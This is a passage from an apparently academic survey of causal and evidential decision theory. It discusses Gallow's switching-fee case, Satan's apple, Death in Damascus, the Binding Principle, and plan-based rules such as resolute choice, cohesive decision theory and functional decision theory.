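Gallow does not conclude that Minimal CDT is false. A causalist could reject the two rules (Ralph Wedgwood and David Barnett both reject the first). She could also hold that no box is permissible when all three are available, as William Harper does of similar cases. Gallow prefers to keep both rules and deny that CDT breaks them.

He argues that an extra option is sometimes relevant. Your boss offers you soda or beer, and you take soda so as not to look like a drunkard. If she offers whiskey as well, you take beer, to avoid seeming either too strait-laced or too intemperate. Your choices are consistent, because the whiskey changed what a beer would signal. The choice between soda and beer was not really part of the choice among three drinks, and the rule about irrelevant alternatives applies only when the smaller choice is truly part of the larger one.

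The boxes are harder to treat this way. Offering C changes neither how much you want any outcome nor how likely each forecast is, given the box you take. By those two tests, choosing between A and B is part of choosing among all three. One could also require your probability of taking each box to be the same in both choices, but then the rule would never apply to anyone who gave the extra option any chance. One could instead require each forecast to have the same probability in both. But those probabilities shift as you make up your mind, so just thinking about one decision would put you in a new one. Gallow finds that hard to make sense of, since you should be able to leave a decision only by choosing.

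He proposes another condition, *No New Cycles*, under which a smaller choice is part of a larger one only if the added options do not form a cycle of preferences with the original ones. Without C, you have only a reason to prefer B to A. Adding C also gives you some reason to prefer A to B, because A is better than C and C is better than B. The choice between A and B is therefore not part of the choice among all three, and neither are the choices made in stages. This means that the two rules do not apply, so CDT does not violate them.

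This may look like a condition made to fit the one case that caused the trouble. It has some content of its own, however, because orthodox CDT can still break the amended rule in a case with no cycle, which Gallow calls Fortunate Prediction. Box F has an exact twin, F\*. If the predictor foresaw you taking either twin, each holds $50 and box G is empty. If she foresaw G, it holds $60 and the twins are empty. She is again 80% accurate, and you start out equally likely to take any box on offer:

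| On offer | Value of F | Value of G |
|---|---|---|
| F and G | $25 | $30 |
| F, F\* and G | $30 | $24 |

Adding a copy of F makes F start ahead of G instead of behind it. Whichever option starts ahead gains a larger lead as you lean towards it, so orthodox CDT ends up endorsing G without the copy and F with it. Best-equilibrium CDT avoids this reversal because it ignores where you started and compares what each option is worth once chosen, which is $40 for F and $48 for G whether or not the copy is available.

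Gallow concedes that redefining the parts of a decision will not get your $60 back.

### A tragedy of the commons with one person in it

He responds differently to the lost money, first pointing out that evidentialists also lose foreseeably, as in Wells's coin toss. But anyone who thinks that case refutes EDT, as some causalists do, should also think that Pay or A refutes Minimal CDT. An evidentialist who keeps her $60, refuses A and takes B finishes $60 ahead of the CDT agent when the boxes have the same contents.

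Gallow's main reply is that someone who cannot bind her later selves is like a group of people who cannot coordinate. In a tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by putting another animal on the shared pasture, and together they ruin it, although none of them has made a mistake. Gallow holds that a series of rational choices can ruin a single person in the same way. He adds that this does not favour either theory. Causalists and evidentialists both face objections of this kind unless they hold that a rational person makes the best plan at the outset and sticks to it. Either can accept this view.

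Schwarz agrees that each choice needs its own assessment, but thinks Gallow has misdescribed the case. The herders end up worse off because each wants his own animals to thrive, whereas your earlier and later selves both want only the largest total payoff. In Schwarz's view, people with a common good cannot fall into such a tragedy.

Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, draws a similar distinction between moral theories. If a theory gives everyone the same aims, people who follow it successfully cannot together defeat those aims. But if parents follow a theory on which each should put her own children first, all the children can end up worse off.

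People who share an aim can still fail to coordinate, like the two friends who meet at the worse café. This kind of failure does not explain why the person with the boxes pays the fee, because she knows what her earlier self did and pays the assistant regardless of what that was.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) poses a better challenge to Schwarz. Two friends agree to split whatever they win. Officials put them in separate rooms, tell one the value of lottery ticket A and the other the value of ticket B, and let each pay a cent to swap the ticket she has heard about for the other one. If a friend hears $1, the minimum value, the other ticket is certain to be worth $2. If she hears any higher value, the other ticket has a 3/7 chance of being worth double and a 4/7 chance of being worth half, so it is worth about 14% more on average. Both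 friends therefore pay. The swaps cancel out, and together the friends lose two cents, even though what benefits one benefits the other.

That example needs a lottery whose average prize is infinite, because otherwise the two tickets could not each always look better than the other. But Spencer constructs a prisoner's dilemma between a person's earlier and later selves using ordinary sums, because the later self has more evidence about the box. So a common aim rules out a tragedy only if the people who share it also assign the same probabilities.

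Do the two selves in Gallow's case share theirs? Suppose that beforehand you think the three forecasts equally likely, and that later you have named A and are about to switch. By CDT's formula, you would then value three of the courses as follows:

| | Before naming a box | About to switch from A |
|---|---|---|
| Name A and keep it | $0 | −$70 |
| Name A, switch to B | −$60 | −$60 |
| Name B and keep it | $0 | $0 |

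The two selves disagree about whether to keep A, although both count the same dollars. Both also think that naming B and keeping it would have been better than what they jointly do. Gallow's description fits to that extent, and Schwarz's objection, as he states it, is too strong.

In other ways the commons is a poor model. Every herder adds to the damage, but the earlier self wastes nothing, because she will pay the fee whichever box she names. She loses the whole $60 in a single step, when she switches, and that step by itself resembles Newcomb's problem. On EDT, keeping A is worth $0 and switching is worth −$60, while on CDT switching is worth $10 more than keeping A, whatever she expects to do. Schwarz's comparison with Newcomb's problem therefore explains the payment better than the commons does. The earlier stage adds only the chance to take B for free, which makes the whole course dominated.

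Schwarz also doubts that the two selves disagree about switching. Suppose the predictor never errs and, before naming a box, you ask only whether to accept the assistant's offer when it comes. If she foresaw you accepting, the box you name will hold the bill and the next one will be empty. If she foresaw you declining, yours will be empty and the next will hold $100. Either way, the next box is worth $100 more than yours, so paying $60 for it leaves you $40 better off, and your earlier self should already favour paying.

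That calculation uses the box you will name as evidence of what the predictor did. If you compare complete courses of action instead, naming a box becomes one of the acts you are choosing, and under CDT it no longer counts as evidence. With the three forecasts equally likely, paying is then $60 worse than not paying. Ahmed objects to this uneven use of evidence. One person can reach both answers about the fee at the same moment, with the same aims and beliefs, depending on whether she counts naming the box among the things she is now deciding.

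## Satan's apple and the walk between two cities: is inability to commit an excuse?

Most of the losses described so far, including Gallow's switching fee, depend on a predictor, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from choosing in stages. Arntzenius and colleagues, who described the two friends paying to swap lottery tickets, also devised a case without a predictor. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, calls this case perhaps the most vivid of the many paradoxes of its kind.

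### An apple in infinitely many slices

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Staying matters most to her, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

In Meacham's numerical version, the first slice is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each slice is worth its size to Eve, and leaving the Garden is worth −10. Satan makes his first offer after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he makes all his offers within two minutes.

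Here is Eve's choice about the first slice, where x is the value of the other slices she takes:

| Other slices she takes | She takes the first slice | She refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | x + ½ | x |
| Infinitely many | x + ½ − 10 | x − 10 |

Taking the slice is better by ½ in both rows, and the same reasoning applies to every later slice. Eve therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, nine units less than if she had refused them all. She can foresee this before the first offer.

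Eve's aims stay the same throughout, and she learns nothing important between choices. She isn't myopic either. Arntzenius and colleagues contrast her with Donald, a man in Purgatory whom God offers two days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. God repeats the offer each time Donald comes out of Hell, and Donald always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. Eve does consider her later choices, but finds that they make no difference to whether she should take the current slice.

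The case works only with infinitely many slices. If Satan offered a hundred and expelled Eve from the Garden for taking all of them, she would take ninety-nine and refuse the last, because that slice alone would trigger the penalty. With infinitely many slices, the penalty never depends on any one of them, and there is no last choice from which to reason backwards. So a sequence of choices can harm someone even without a predictor, but if she has fixed aims, a good memory and ordinary expected-utility reasoning, it does this kind of harm only when the sequence is infinite.

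### What a plan can do for Eve

If Eve had to pick all her slices in a single decision, the argument for taking everything would fail. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her with someone choosing clothes for a party. If he has finitely many outfits and his green trousers go better with everything than his other trousers do, his best outfit includes them. But Eve has no best selection. The first n slices are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so one more is always better, yet taking all of them is a disaster. She therefore need not include a given slice just because adding it would improve any selection. The most useful advice is to pick a large number, since ten slices already give her 99.9% of the apple.

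If Satan offers the slices one by one but Eve can bind herself, she is in much the same position. She can commit at the start to taking the first million slices and no others. But the commitment would have to be perfect. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later slice anyway, independently of the rest, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

If Eve cannot bind herself, her best choice depends on how she thinks each choice will influence the next. She should refuse the first slice if taking it would lead her to take all the others and refusing it would lead her to refuse them. CDT requires her to take every slice only if she is always sure that her present choice will not influence later ones. In that case, planning to stop after a million slices does not help, because taking the next one is still better when Satan offers it.

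Arntzenius and colleagues accept this conclusion and try to make it more palatable by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles. Each advisor decides about one slice and cares only about Eve's interests. No advisor can affect what the others do, so each should say yes to his slice, and together they get Eve expelled. Schwarz's claim that people with a common good cannot fall into a tragedy of the commons therefore fails for infinite groups, even if their members share the same beliefs.

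An EDT advisor might refuse. If he thinks the others reason as he does, his refusal is evidence that they will refuse too. Bales argues similarly in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* that, on a natural reading of the story, Eve's taking one slice is strong evidence that she will take others. If we ignore what her choice indicates about how much of the rest of the apple she will get, EDT recommends refusing the first slice when taking it raises her probability of expulsion by more than five percentage points. For the tenth slice, a hundredth of a point is enough. Meacham avoids this complication by assuming that Eve's choices are no evidence about one another, in which case both theories lead to her expulsion from the Garden.

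### An appointment in Damascus

Death in Damascus, a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978, also involves a predictor. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

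In the decision problem, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book that names a city for the next day. Someone wrote the entry weeks ago, based on a highly reliable prediction. The man will die if he is in that city and live otherwise. This is the Left and Right boxes problem with his life as the prize, so neither city is ratifiable.

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) argues that this is no problem for CDT. As the man deliberates, he should become more confident that he will choose whichever city currently looks better, and revise his opinion about which city is in the book accordingly. His preference may swing back and forth if he makes these adjustments in large jumps, but if he makes them gradually, he reaches a point where he thinks each city is equally likely to be in the book. Neither city then looks better, so he only has to break a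 tie. Gibbard and Harper also attributed the strangeness to the case, not the theory.

An EDT agent has no such trouble. The online article *Death in Damascus* explains that he expects to die in either city, so he goes wherever he can spend his last day more comfortably. Meacham observes that the instability does not make a causalist act strangely in this version, since he too ends up in one city or the other.

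### The same journey, one step at a time

Reed Richter suggested a variant in 1986 in which the instability does affect what the causalist does. The man now stands halfway between the cities and decides on each step separately. Either city is an hour's walk away, and night falls in five hours. If he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him, which would be much worse than meeting Death in a city. He is also tired, hungry and thirsty, so he wants to arrive as soon as possible.

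Meacham describes what happens if he follows CDT. If he sets out for Aleppo, he becomes more confident as he gets closer that he will end up there, and therefore that Death will be there. So he turns back towards Damascus, until the same thing happens on that side. He keeps switching until he has only just enough time to reach a city, and then walks to the nearer one. He has wasted four of his five hours, and Death is probably waiting for him anyway.

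An example with numbers shows why he keeps turning back. Suppose he values survival at 1,000 and each extra hour in the desert at −1. If he thinks the book is 51% likely to say Aleppo, CDT gives him a 49% chance of surviving there and a 51% chance in Damascus. Damascus is then worth 20 more, while going back adds at most two hours to his walk. An EDT agent gives himself the same slim chance in both cities, so he picks one and walks straight there.

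One might object that a man who understands himself would not become more confident about Aleppo as he approached it, because he would know that he was going to turn round. Meacham replies that if the man's confidence stayed the same, he would have no reason to turn round, so he would reach Aleppo, and his confidence should have risen after all. To avoid the puzzle, Meacham adds that after each step the man may stumble one or more further steps in random directions. Being nearer to Aleppo then makes him more likely to end up there, whatever he intends.

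Armendt's defence of the single choice does not easily apply to the walk. In the original problem, the man breaks the tie once and rides off. On the walk, breaking the tie takes him one step closer to a city, so the options are no longer balanced when he has to choose again.

Like Eve, he would benefit from being able to bind himself. Choosing a city to bind himself to would be as unstable as the original choice, because Death would probably have foreseen it. But he would have to choose only once, and he would be out of the desert in an hour.

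### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues do not think Eve's expulsion counts against decision theory. They say that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and that this inability is not a defect of rationality. Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the *Binding Principle*: if a theory of decision making has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed that this is their view.

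The principle needs a restriction, because it would otherwise excuse a rule to maximise expected utility if you can bind yourself and minimise it if you cannot. This rule gives terrible advice only to people who cannot bind themselves, but that does not excuse it. Meacham therefore suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's present beliefs, desires and options.

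The principle has different consequences for the two theories. The table applies it to cases in which at least one of them seems to do badly:

| Case | Theory in trouble | What an agent who can bind herself does |
|---|---|---|
| Satan's apple | Both | Commits herself to a finite number of slices |
| The stepwise walk | CDT | Commits herself to one city and walks there |
| Transparent boxes | EDT | Commits herself to one box before the prediction |
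| Baseball bets | EDT | Commits herself to the Yankees before the announcements |
| Newcomb's problem, with a prediction made before her birth | CDT | Still takes both boxes |

Causalists use the transparent boxes and the baseball bets to show that evidentialists also sometimes end up poor. Under the Binding Principle, these losses no longer count against EDT. But a causalist still ends up poor when the prediction was made before she was born. Meacham concludes that the principle strengthens the argument from riches against CDT. A causalist can still reply that one-boxers merely had fuller boxes, but she can no longer add that evidentialists have the same problem.

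The principle also excuses CDT for the wasted hours in the desert. It would excuse the fee in Gallow's case too, because someone who could bind herself to a plan would name a box and keep it.

The Adversarial Offer makes the principle look less reasonable. The principle excuses the buyer's payment on Monday, because a buyer who could bind himself would not pay. But a buyer with that ability would instead commit to buying a box, and lose more on average. Blaming a loss on the lack of an ability is odd when the ability would have made him lose more. A defender could answer that the principle excuses only Monday's payment, and that the bad purchase still counts against CDT because the buyer makes it with or without the ability.

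### Rules that recommend themselves

The principle also affects another test of decision theories. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a method for making a series of decisions is itself a decision, so we can use a decision rule to work out which rule it would be best to follow. Meacham makes this precise with the idea of a *comprehensive strategy*, which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. A rule is *self-recommending*, given an agent's beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

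A theory can fail this test without being defective. Suppose you know that a coin landed heads but expect to forget this before you can bet on it. EDT may then rank always betting on heads above following EDT, but only because your later self will have worse information. Similarly, if you now care about everyone's happiness but expect to care only about money later, you would not want your later self to pursue her aims efficiently. And the drinker ranks an evening of soda at the bar above staying in, but expects that she won't stick to soda. Meacham therefore sets aside agents who expect to lose information, change their desires or depart from the rule.

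Both theories still fail, because each ranks another rule far above itself. For EDT, before the prediction in the transparent boxes problem, that rule is to take one box regardless of what the boxes contain. For CDT, in Satan's apple, it is a rule that makes Eve stop after a hundred slices. Those rules may give poor advice elsewhere, but these failures give us some reason to look for a rule that avoids them.

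Meacham finds that, for agents who can bind themselves, both theories recommend themselves in these cases. An evidentialist commits herself to one box before she looks, and a causalist commits herself to a finite number of slices, so no other rule does noticeably better by either theory's own standards. Under the Binding Principle, the theories' failures when agents cannot bind themselves therefore do not count against them.

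### Meacham's case against the excuse

Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it with an old defence of CDT, that decision instability usually disappears if the agent can toss a coin or randomise in some other way. Philosophers call a choice to act on the result of a chance event a *mixed act*. Causalists have used mixed acts in three ways:

- They can say that everyone is able to perform mixed acts. Meacham finds this implausible, because people often have no suitable device and it is hard to see how they could randomise without one.
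- They can restrict decision theory to agents who do have this ability. But then it gives no advice to the rest of us.
- They can say that a bad result for agents who cannot randomise does not count against a theory. This matches the Binding Principle, and Meacham thinks it fails for a simple reason: giving someone a coin gives her a different problem.

In Death in Damascus, the man has almost no chance of surviving. If he can toss a coin that Death cannot predict, his chance rises to 50%. But the usefulness of a coin doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice to people who don't have one, just as the usefulness of omniscience doesn't excuse bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. Armendt, who thinks CDT handles the original problem well, also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

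Meacham says the same about binding. If a theory leads Eve to disaster, it does not help to point out that she would have been fine with more options, because she does not have those options.

The comparison is inexact because an unpredictable coin would give the man an even chance of survival, which neither city offers. Binding would give Eve no outcome that she couldn't reach by her own free choices, since she could take a million slices and then refuse the rest. Her inability to bind herself is therefore a worse excuse than the man's lack of a coin, because a good outcome was open to her all along and only her way of choosing kept her from it.

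Meacham thinks the Binding Principle gets its appeal from a more sensible principle, that we should not blame a decision rule for failing to avoid a bad result if *no* rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules do avoid these results, including one Meacham describes, *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to act as she would have bound herself to act given her initial beliefs and desires. Under this theory, Eve may stop after some large finite number of slices, even though nothing prevents her from taking more. On Meacham's reading, the theories of Gauthier, Bratman and McClennen *require* her to stop if she had planned to.

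Arntzenius and colleagues would object that once Eve has taken a million slices, taking one more has a higher expected utility than refusing. Meacham can accept this, because he is questioning whether agents should maximise expected utility at each step. Any rule that keeps Eve in the Garden must at some point require her to refuse a slice that she could have taken without being expelled. By the millionth slice, she loses almost nothing by refusing. In Newcomb's problem, the same rule requires the agent to take one box if she would have committed herself to doing so beforehand. With the contents of the boxes held fixed, this costs her $1,000, which a causalist may find harder to accept.

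### Binding as part of ideal rationality

Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea behind the excuse. He considers the view that an ideally rational agent *needs* an ability to bind herself, whereas Arntzenius and colleagues say only that she should welcome it. He notes that the ability would help in many areas besides puzzles about infinity, such as game theory, where rational players often do badly because they cannot make credible threats or promises. He also accepts Meacham's comparison with randomising but draws the opposite conclusion, because he has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise. In *Dicing with death*, he suggests that deciding to randomise may be better than the alternatives even when no state of decision or indecision is stable.

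On this view, Eve's problem is that she falls short of the ideal, even if she follows the right theory. This would explain why CDT leads her to disaster without implying that it gives the wrong verdict on any slice. The view also avoids the complaint that we are changing the subject, since a theory of ideal rationality may specify which abilities an ideal agent has.

But people who lack these abilities still have to make choices. Meacham objected that a decision theory restricted to agents who can randomise gives the rest of us no guidance, and the same objection applies here. Binding would also have to be implausibly perfect to work in Satan's apple, because even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at each slice would undo it. And if, as Schwarz thinks, a bound agent carries out her plan without deciding anything, the ability to bind oneself doesn't settle whether someone who is still free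 to decide should take the next slice.

### Bad sequences without irrational acts

Hedden also defends agents like Eve, but his defense doesn't depend on what they would do if they could bind themselves. In a thesis chapter that he later published as *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013), he argues that a bad sequence doesn't show that anything in it was irrational. He uses the term *diachronic tragedy* for cases in which someone's preferences lead her, step by step, to complete a sequence even though, at every stage, she prefers some other possible sequence. Satan's apple is one of his examples.

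Another case comes from Parfit. A twenty-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist who will inherit $100,000 at sixty, by which time he expects to be an equally fervent rightist. He can now sign a contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At sixty, he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. At twenty he prefers to sign, whatever his older self will do, and at sixty he prefers to donate, whatever his younger self did. The two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

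Many philosophers infer from such cases that the preferences involved are irrational. Hedden thinks the best argument for this is the following:

1. Preferences are irrational if they can put you in a position where, whatever you do, you will have done something you rationally ought not to have done.
2. Tragic preferences can do this. Either you will fail to perform some act that you ought to perform, or you will complete a sequence that you ought not to complete.
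3. So tragic preferences are irrational.

He rejects the second premise because it assumes that "ought" applies to sequences. He counts only present decisions as options, so deciding now to carry out a sequence may be irrational, but completing the sequence is not a further option that you could be wrong to take.

Whether the nobleman acts irrationally therefore depends on what he believes about his decisions. If he thinks he will carry out whatever he decides now, he ought to decide to make the early gift and not the late one. It would be irrational to sign the contract and leave the rest for later. But suppose he makes that decision at twenty, wrongly expecting it to last, and at sixty he reconsiders and gives to the right. He has wasted all his money, yet he decided rationally both times. The same is true if he never thought he could control his older self.

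For the apple, this means that Eve makes a mistake if she thinks that deciding now to stop after a million slices would make her stop, but doesn't decide to. If she thinks her present decision will make no difference later, she can take every slice without making an irrational decision. Arntzenius and colleagues say something similar about Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent, and he says "0" every time. They hold that he was irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him more likely to win, but didn't.

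Hedden notes that one could instead conclude that rationality requires the ability to bind oneself, which is close to the view that attracts Schwarz. He also points out that every sequence of choices in Satan's apple is worse than some other. Even if Eve could settle everything at once, she would have to choose a plan she could have improved. So if it were irrational to carry out a sequence when a better one was available, Eve would be irrational whatever she did.

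This defence may seem to excuse too much. Suppose someone prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple, and pays ten cents for each of three swaps that leave her with the pies she started with. If a bad sequence is never evidence of irrationality, it seems that we can't criticise her. Hedden replies that we can criticise her preferences directly. Preferring one pie to another is reasonable only if there is more reason to want the first. There can't be more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple, so at least one of her preferences lacks support. Wanting first to stay in the Garden and second to have more apple doesn't have this problem.

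Doody still has to explain why some sequences of choices seem so foolish. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, he suggests that we want to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, and that a sequence seems irrational to us when it reveals something unflattering that we could have hidden. For example, someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, and then another to swap back, could have hidden her change of mind by keeping the apple.

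The man walking back and forth in the desert also makes a poor impression, which on Doody's account would be weak evidence that he has chosen irrationally. But critics of CDT do not have to judge his walk as a whole, because EDT and CDT already disagree the first time he turns round. On EDT, he has almost no chance of surviving in either city and so no reason to go back. Hedden's argument applies only to sequences whose steps are all rational, and the two theories disagree about whether turning back is rational.

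## Rules that evaluate whole plans

Hedden and Doody keep the practice of judging one act at a time and try to explain why bad sequences need not discredit it. Other philosophers have proposed replacing it with rules that tell the agent to compare whole plans and follow the best one, even when another act now looks better. The rules differ over the moment from which she should compare the plans and over what she should think a plan can influence.

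### Comparing plans again at every step

Comparing whole plans makes little difference if the agent does it afresh before each act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an artificial agent that alternates between acting and observing. Let s be some fact that the agent cannot observe, such as what a predictor has put in a box. Let h be everything it has done and seen so far, a its next act, and π its plan for all its remaining acts. The theories assign s these probabilities:

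EDT, judging the next act: P(s | h, a)

EDT, judging the whole plan: P(s | h, π)

CDT, judging either: P(s | h)

EDT has two versions because the agent can treat either its next act or its whole plan as evidence. Under CDT the agent treats neither as evidence, so there is only one version.

The two versions of EDT can disagree. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats and also has unpleasant effects. You can pay a doctor to test you and remove it, and you may later meet a kitten. Both versions recommend leaving the kitten alone, since stroking it is a sign of the parasite. If your whole plan counts as evidence, planning to ignore kittens is already a sign of good health, so you don't pay for the doctor. If only your next act counts, you can't get that evidence until you meet a kitten, so you see the doctor, as a CDT agent would.

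Neither version of EDT recommends taking one box when the contents are visible, because Everitt and colleagues accept a plan only if each act in it still ranks best when the agent has to choose.

The version of CDT proposed by Everitt and colleagues gives a new result in the Adversarial Offer, where the seller has probably left empty whichever box the buyer will choose. The buyer described by Oesterheld and Conitzer pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid the offer, because he then treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict. Under their formula, Everitt and colleagues would have him treat the purchase as an intervention, like Monday's choice, and value it at $0.50 or more. He would keep his $0.20 and then buy a box that is probably empty.

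To get further than this, a rule has to make the agent stick to a ranking of plans that she would no longer give.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser ranks the plans once, resolves to follow the best one, and later acts on that resolution. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor dropped in time, because what was best when she made it determines what she does afterwards. If she hears about Newcomb's boxes on Monday, she resolves to take one box. The predictor discovers this on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she takes one box without having paid for a commitment device.

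Resolute choice violates a principle that McClennen calls *separability*, which says that what you should do at a given point depends only on the choices and outcomes that still lie ahead. If the woman from the earlier example is a sophisticated chooser, she respects separability, so at the bar she orders what she would have ordered if she had simply found herself there. If she is a resolute chooser, she orders soda because that was her plan when she left home.

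Resolute choice gives up separability, as a case with transparent boxes illustrates. Two people each see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. The first resolved last week to take only the million, while the second had never heard of the predictor until now. They have the same options, desires and information about the boxes, yet resolute choice requires the first to leave the $1,000 and permits the second to take it.

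Greene objects instead that the rule helps too few people. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't hear of the predictor until the boxes are ready. She has made no resolution, so she takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000. The same objection applies to any rule that requires an actual resolution, intention or promise.

### From which moment?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposed a rule that applies even if you made no resolution. In Greene's restatement, if following a plan would have maximised expected utility at some earlier time, you should perform its acts when their time comes. The rule does not specify the earlier time, so you should take one box if you judge the plans from Monday, before the prediction, but both if you judge them from Tuesday night.

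Gauthier's later rule, which he used to defend drinking the toxin, is to compare keeping an assurance with never having given it. Greene points out that this works for assurances but not for threats. If a threat fails to deter someone, carrying it out usually leaves you worse off than if you had never made it, so under the rule you should back down. Anyone who can predict this will ignore your threats.

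Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a rule they call *policy-CDT*, under which the agent follows the plan that CDT would have chosen just before the first decision in the problem. In the Adversarial Offer with an opt-out, that moment is on Monday, after the seller's forecast. The buyer therefore refuses the fee and buys a box, as he would have bound himself to do on Monday.

If the seller approaches him only on Tuesday, he has no earlier decision from which to plan, so he buys a box as an ordinary CDT agent would.

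Starting from the first decision also seems arbitrary. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday the predictor scans your brain, and on Saturday you face Newcomb's boxes. Your first decision comes before the scan, so policy-CDT recommends taking one box. Without the peppermint decision, your first decision would come on Saturday, after the scan, and policy-CDT would recommend taking both. Yet the peppermint has no effect on the scan or the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that causalists may find this unacceptable.

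The version in which the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision raises a similar difficulty. On a literal reading of policy-CDT, each spouse faces only one decision. He would buy a box on Tuesday, so she pays $0.20 on Monday to stop him, and the certain loss returns. One could treat the couple as a single planner, but policy-CDT has no rule for when two people count as one. Oesterheld and Conitzer leave the question open.

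### Cohesive expected utility

Meacham avoids the peppermint problem by judging every plan from the same place, the agent's initial beliefs and desires. His cohesive decision theory gives each comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face, this value:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

CS is the strategy, and the sum runs over all the ways the world could be. For each such way w, ic gives the agent's initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and iu(w) is how much she initially values w. The theory is evidential if the colon stands for ordinary conditional probability, and causal if it stands for CDT's way of supposing an act. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem.

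An agent who follows this rule needs no willpower, foresight or prior resolution. The rule requires her to do what she *would* have bound herself to do, so it applies even if she first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her.

Meacham reports that several people have asked why an agent should act on her initial beliefs when she now has better ones. He replies that the strategy already takes account of what she has learned, because it assigns acts to decision problems and her current beliefs are part of the problem. Under a good strategy, for example, she might carry an umbrella when she believes it is raining. She uses her initial beliefs only to choose between strategies.

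Those initial beliefs are harder to specify. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent ever had, and finds the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence more attractive. Greene objects that the causal version then cannot give clear advice about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the prediction takes place at noon on July 1, 2017. Taking one box is the better strategy if that moment is still to come, and taking both is better if it has passed. An agent without evidence does not know the date, and it is difficult to say what probability she should give to its being earlier than that.

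The probability she needs also varies widely between cases. Let w now be her probability, without any evidence, that the prediction is still to come. With a 99% predictor, a strategy of taking one box gains her $979,000 if the prediction is still to come and costs her $1,000 otherwise, so it is better when w is above about one in a thousand. In the Adversarial Offer, buying a box loses $0.25 on average if the seller has not yet made her forecast. If the seller has made it, and each box has an even chance of being full, the purchase is worth $0.50 by CDT's formula. The causal version therefore recommends buying a box unless w is above two thirds. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely would take one box from Newcomb's predictor but still lose money to the seller.

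The evidential version does not need a date, since a strategy of taking one box is evidence of a full box no matter when the prediction happens. But Greene thinks a good theory should also permit smoking in the smoking lesion case. The evidential version does not, because even from the initial standpoint, a strategy of not smoking is evidence that one has no lesion.

Meacham admits that his rules have other odd results. Under these rules, the drinker should go to the bar because the best strategy is to go and order soda, even though she expects to drink once she is there. This advice is good only if she will order soda.

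He also sketches a version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and looks for the best overall assignment. He doesn't apply it to the married couple, but it could help them. An evidential version would compare pairs of strategies for the couple, and in the best pair she refuses the fee and he refuses the boxes.

### Choosing a state of mind or a disposition

Wolfgang Spohn keeps CDT but, as in the toxin puzzle, adds the state of mind that produces the act to the description of the problem. The predictor examined this state on Tuesday, so it is a cause of both the prediction and the act. An agent who treats her state of mind as part of what she is deciding can then take one box for causal reasons. An ordinary causalist will deny that she can decide on Wednesday what her state of mind was on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret Spohn's theory as recommending that the agent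 buy nothing from their seller.

Justin Fisher's *disposition-based decision theory* evaluates lasting tendencies to choose in a certain way. Schwarz groups it with theories on which you choose an act because people who do well in your situation are disposed to perform it. On these theories, the reasons for becoming a one-boxer are also reasons for taking one box, so you don't need to bind yourself. Their defenders must still explain why the merits of a disposition carry over to each act that results from it, which Gauthier's critics deny.

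### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid choosing a moment. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. They compare her and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure that will usually reach the same result as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the forecast *subjunctively depends* on the procedure. A lesion that makes people like smoking does not, so FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case.

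FDT's formula resembles CDT's:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(act = a), x]

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(f(x) = a)]

E[V] is the expected payoff, and x is what the agent has observed. "Do" marks an intervention, which means imagining one thing set to a certain value and changing only what depends on it. A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on f(x), the output of her procedure when it receives x. The CDT agent updates her beliefs on x, while the FDT agent uses x to identify which output she is choosing.

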